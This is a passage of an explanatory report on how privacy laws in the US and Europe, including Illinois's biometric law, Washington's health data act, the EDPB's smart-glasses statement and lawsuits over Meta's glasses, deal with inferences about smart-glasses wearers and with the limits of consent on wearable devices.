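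Illinois's biometric law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, or hand or face geometry. Companies need written permission to collect them, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law does not mention gender, mood, religion or gaze direction. Lawyers could argue over whether eye tracking involves an iris scan, because the camera films the iris but the software may use only the pupil and corneal reflections. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that the law does not cover face data that cannot identify anyone, which would help a company whose eye tracker cannot recognise people.

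Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closest to regulating an inference regardless of its source. It covers health information that a company derives from other data, explicitly including through machine learning. A company needs consent to collect more of this information than a requested service requires, and signed authorisation to sell it. The law would cover the label "depressed" whether the company inferred it from pupil, shopping or sleep data. It would not normally cover inferences about gender or religion, and whether it covers an ordinary bad mood is unclear.

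**Neural data.** California, Colorado, Montana and Connecticut have added protections for data measured from the nervous system. These laws probably won't help much with cameras, because California excludes information inferred from non-neural data and Montana excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation. A wristband that measures electrical signals could fall under some of these laws, but an eye camera used to infer the same mood would not. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the MIND Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data together with related data such as eye movements.

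The 2026 lawsuits over Meta's glasses don't address these questions. For example, the California class action described in the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' compendium concerns human review of the footage, not inferences about the wearer.

### Regulators' attention to the wearer

Most recent European action on smart glasses is meant to protect bystanders. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, names hidden filming, recorded background conversations, and face and voice recognition as risks. Its seven paragraphs on uses and risks do not mention guessing the wearer's gender, mood or beliefs. The closest reference is a remark about employee monitoring. In the press release, the EDPB's chair adds that children are at risk when they use the glasses and when others film them.

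The statement treats the wearer mainly as someone who could violate other people's privacy. Wearers who share a video only with a friend are exempt from the GDPR, but those who post it publicly become controllers. The statement does protect wearers in one way, because the exemption for private use does not extend to the maker of the glasses or the provider of an app or AI service. A company therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by arguing that its customer was only using the glasses at home.

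The statement is not binding and names no manufacturer, as Luis Rijo notes in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (2026).

The G7 compendium warns that raw readings from motion sensors can reveal a wearer's mood, physical health or driving habits, and that wearers may not realise this. It adds that wearers rarely get access to the raw data, so they cannot check whether a conclusion is accurate. The compendium takes these warnings from European reports of 2014 and 2019, so regulators recognised the problem long before today's glasses. *Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, lists information about the wearer that glasses may process, such as places visited, times of use and content viewed.

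The EDPB also cites a paper from the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection. Datensicherheit.de's *Extended Reality* (2026) reports that the paper makes recommendations for policymakers and developers of extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality.

#### Court cases and proposed changes

The European cases of 2026 also mainly concern people in front of the camera. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which consumer and other groups asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses. They also want to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. A ruling is due by 24 December. On 24 November, Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban, arguing that buyers were not told that using the glasses in public can violate privacy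 law.

A German bill against digital violence would probably also cover smart glasses, according to *Träger von Smart Glasses nicht unter Generalverdacht stellen* (2026), a press release from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. Bitkom supports preventing secret recordings but opposes a blanket ban on the glasses.

Proposed changes to the GDPR could affect wearers more directly. Soares reports that the EU's member states want to recognise legitimate interest explicitly as a basis for training AI. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to such training, but the member states' version removes it, so a company could sometimes continue despite an objection. If this becomes law, companies might find it easier to use wearers' recordings to train a model that infers gender or habits. They would still need a legal basis for running the model on a particular person,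 and people would keep their existing right to stop profiling for direct marketing.

### Whether consent can work on a wearable

Regulators doubt that wearers' consent is always meaningful. The G7 compendium questions consent that companies bundle with their general terms or require before someone can use the device. Wearers may also not know what they are agreeing to, because most people would not take a request for "eye tracking" to mean that an app might estimate their gender or mood.

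Consent is even harder to get from bystanders than from wearers, because a wearer has an account and a screen on which a company can ask beforehand. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's view that consent obtained after a recording is invalid.

Regulators differ in how much responsibility they place on users. The EDPB insists that companies cannot pass their duties on to users, while UODO, the Polish regulator, advises wearers in a leaflet to read the manual, adjust the privacy settings and limit permissions. This advice is sensible, but it helps only if the settings distinguish between using gaze to control a menu and using it for profiling.

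The industry generally prefers better information and design to bans. The XR Association, which represents virtual and augmented reality companies, accepts that the industry needs to rethink how it informs consumers and whether they have a real choice about data collection. It wants to share responsibility without placing unrealistic burdens on consumers, and to leave room for different business models.

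Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) argues that sensing something is not the same as recording it, since glasses might process a picture to recognise an object without storing the picture. The guide also cites a representative survey in which 43% of Germans aged 16 or over had used smart glasses or would like to, although 76% did not want others to film them with such glasses. The figures do not indicate whether people who want to use the glasses would agree to profiling.

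Distinguishing sensing from recording helps bystanders much more than wearers. A deleted picture cannot end up online, but a company can delete an image and still keep what it inferred about the wearer. Japan's regulator has addressed a similar problem with advertising displays that estimate the age or gender of people in front of them. According to the G7 compendium, if a display captures an identifiable face image, the operator must state that it uses these estimates to choose ads, even if it deletes the image immediately.

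One practical solution would be to ask for consent to each use of the data instead of each sensor. This would fit the survey by Steil and colleagues, in which people's willingness to share eye data depended on its use. But someone who wears smart glasses all day might get so many requests that they stop reading them. Companies could reduce the number by turning profiling off by default and asking only when someone wants a feature that depends on it.

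Bitkom also wants assessments of smart glasses to be required to consider accessibility. Accessibility is a good argument against banning the glasses, but it also strengthens the regulators' objection to bundled consent, because people who depend on the glasses cannot easily refuse consent.
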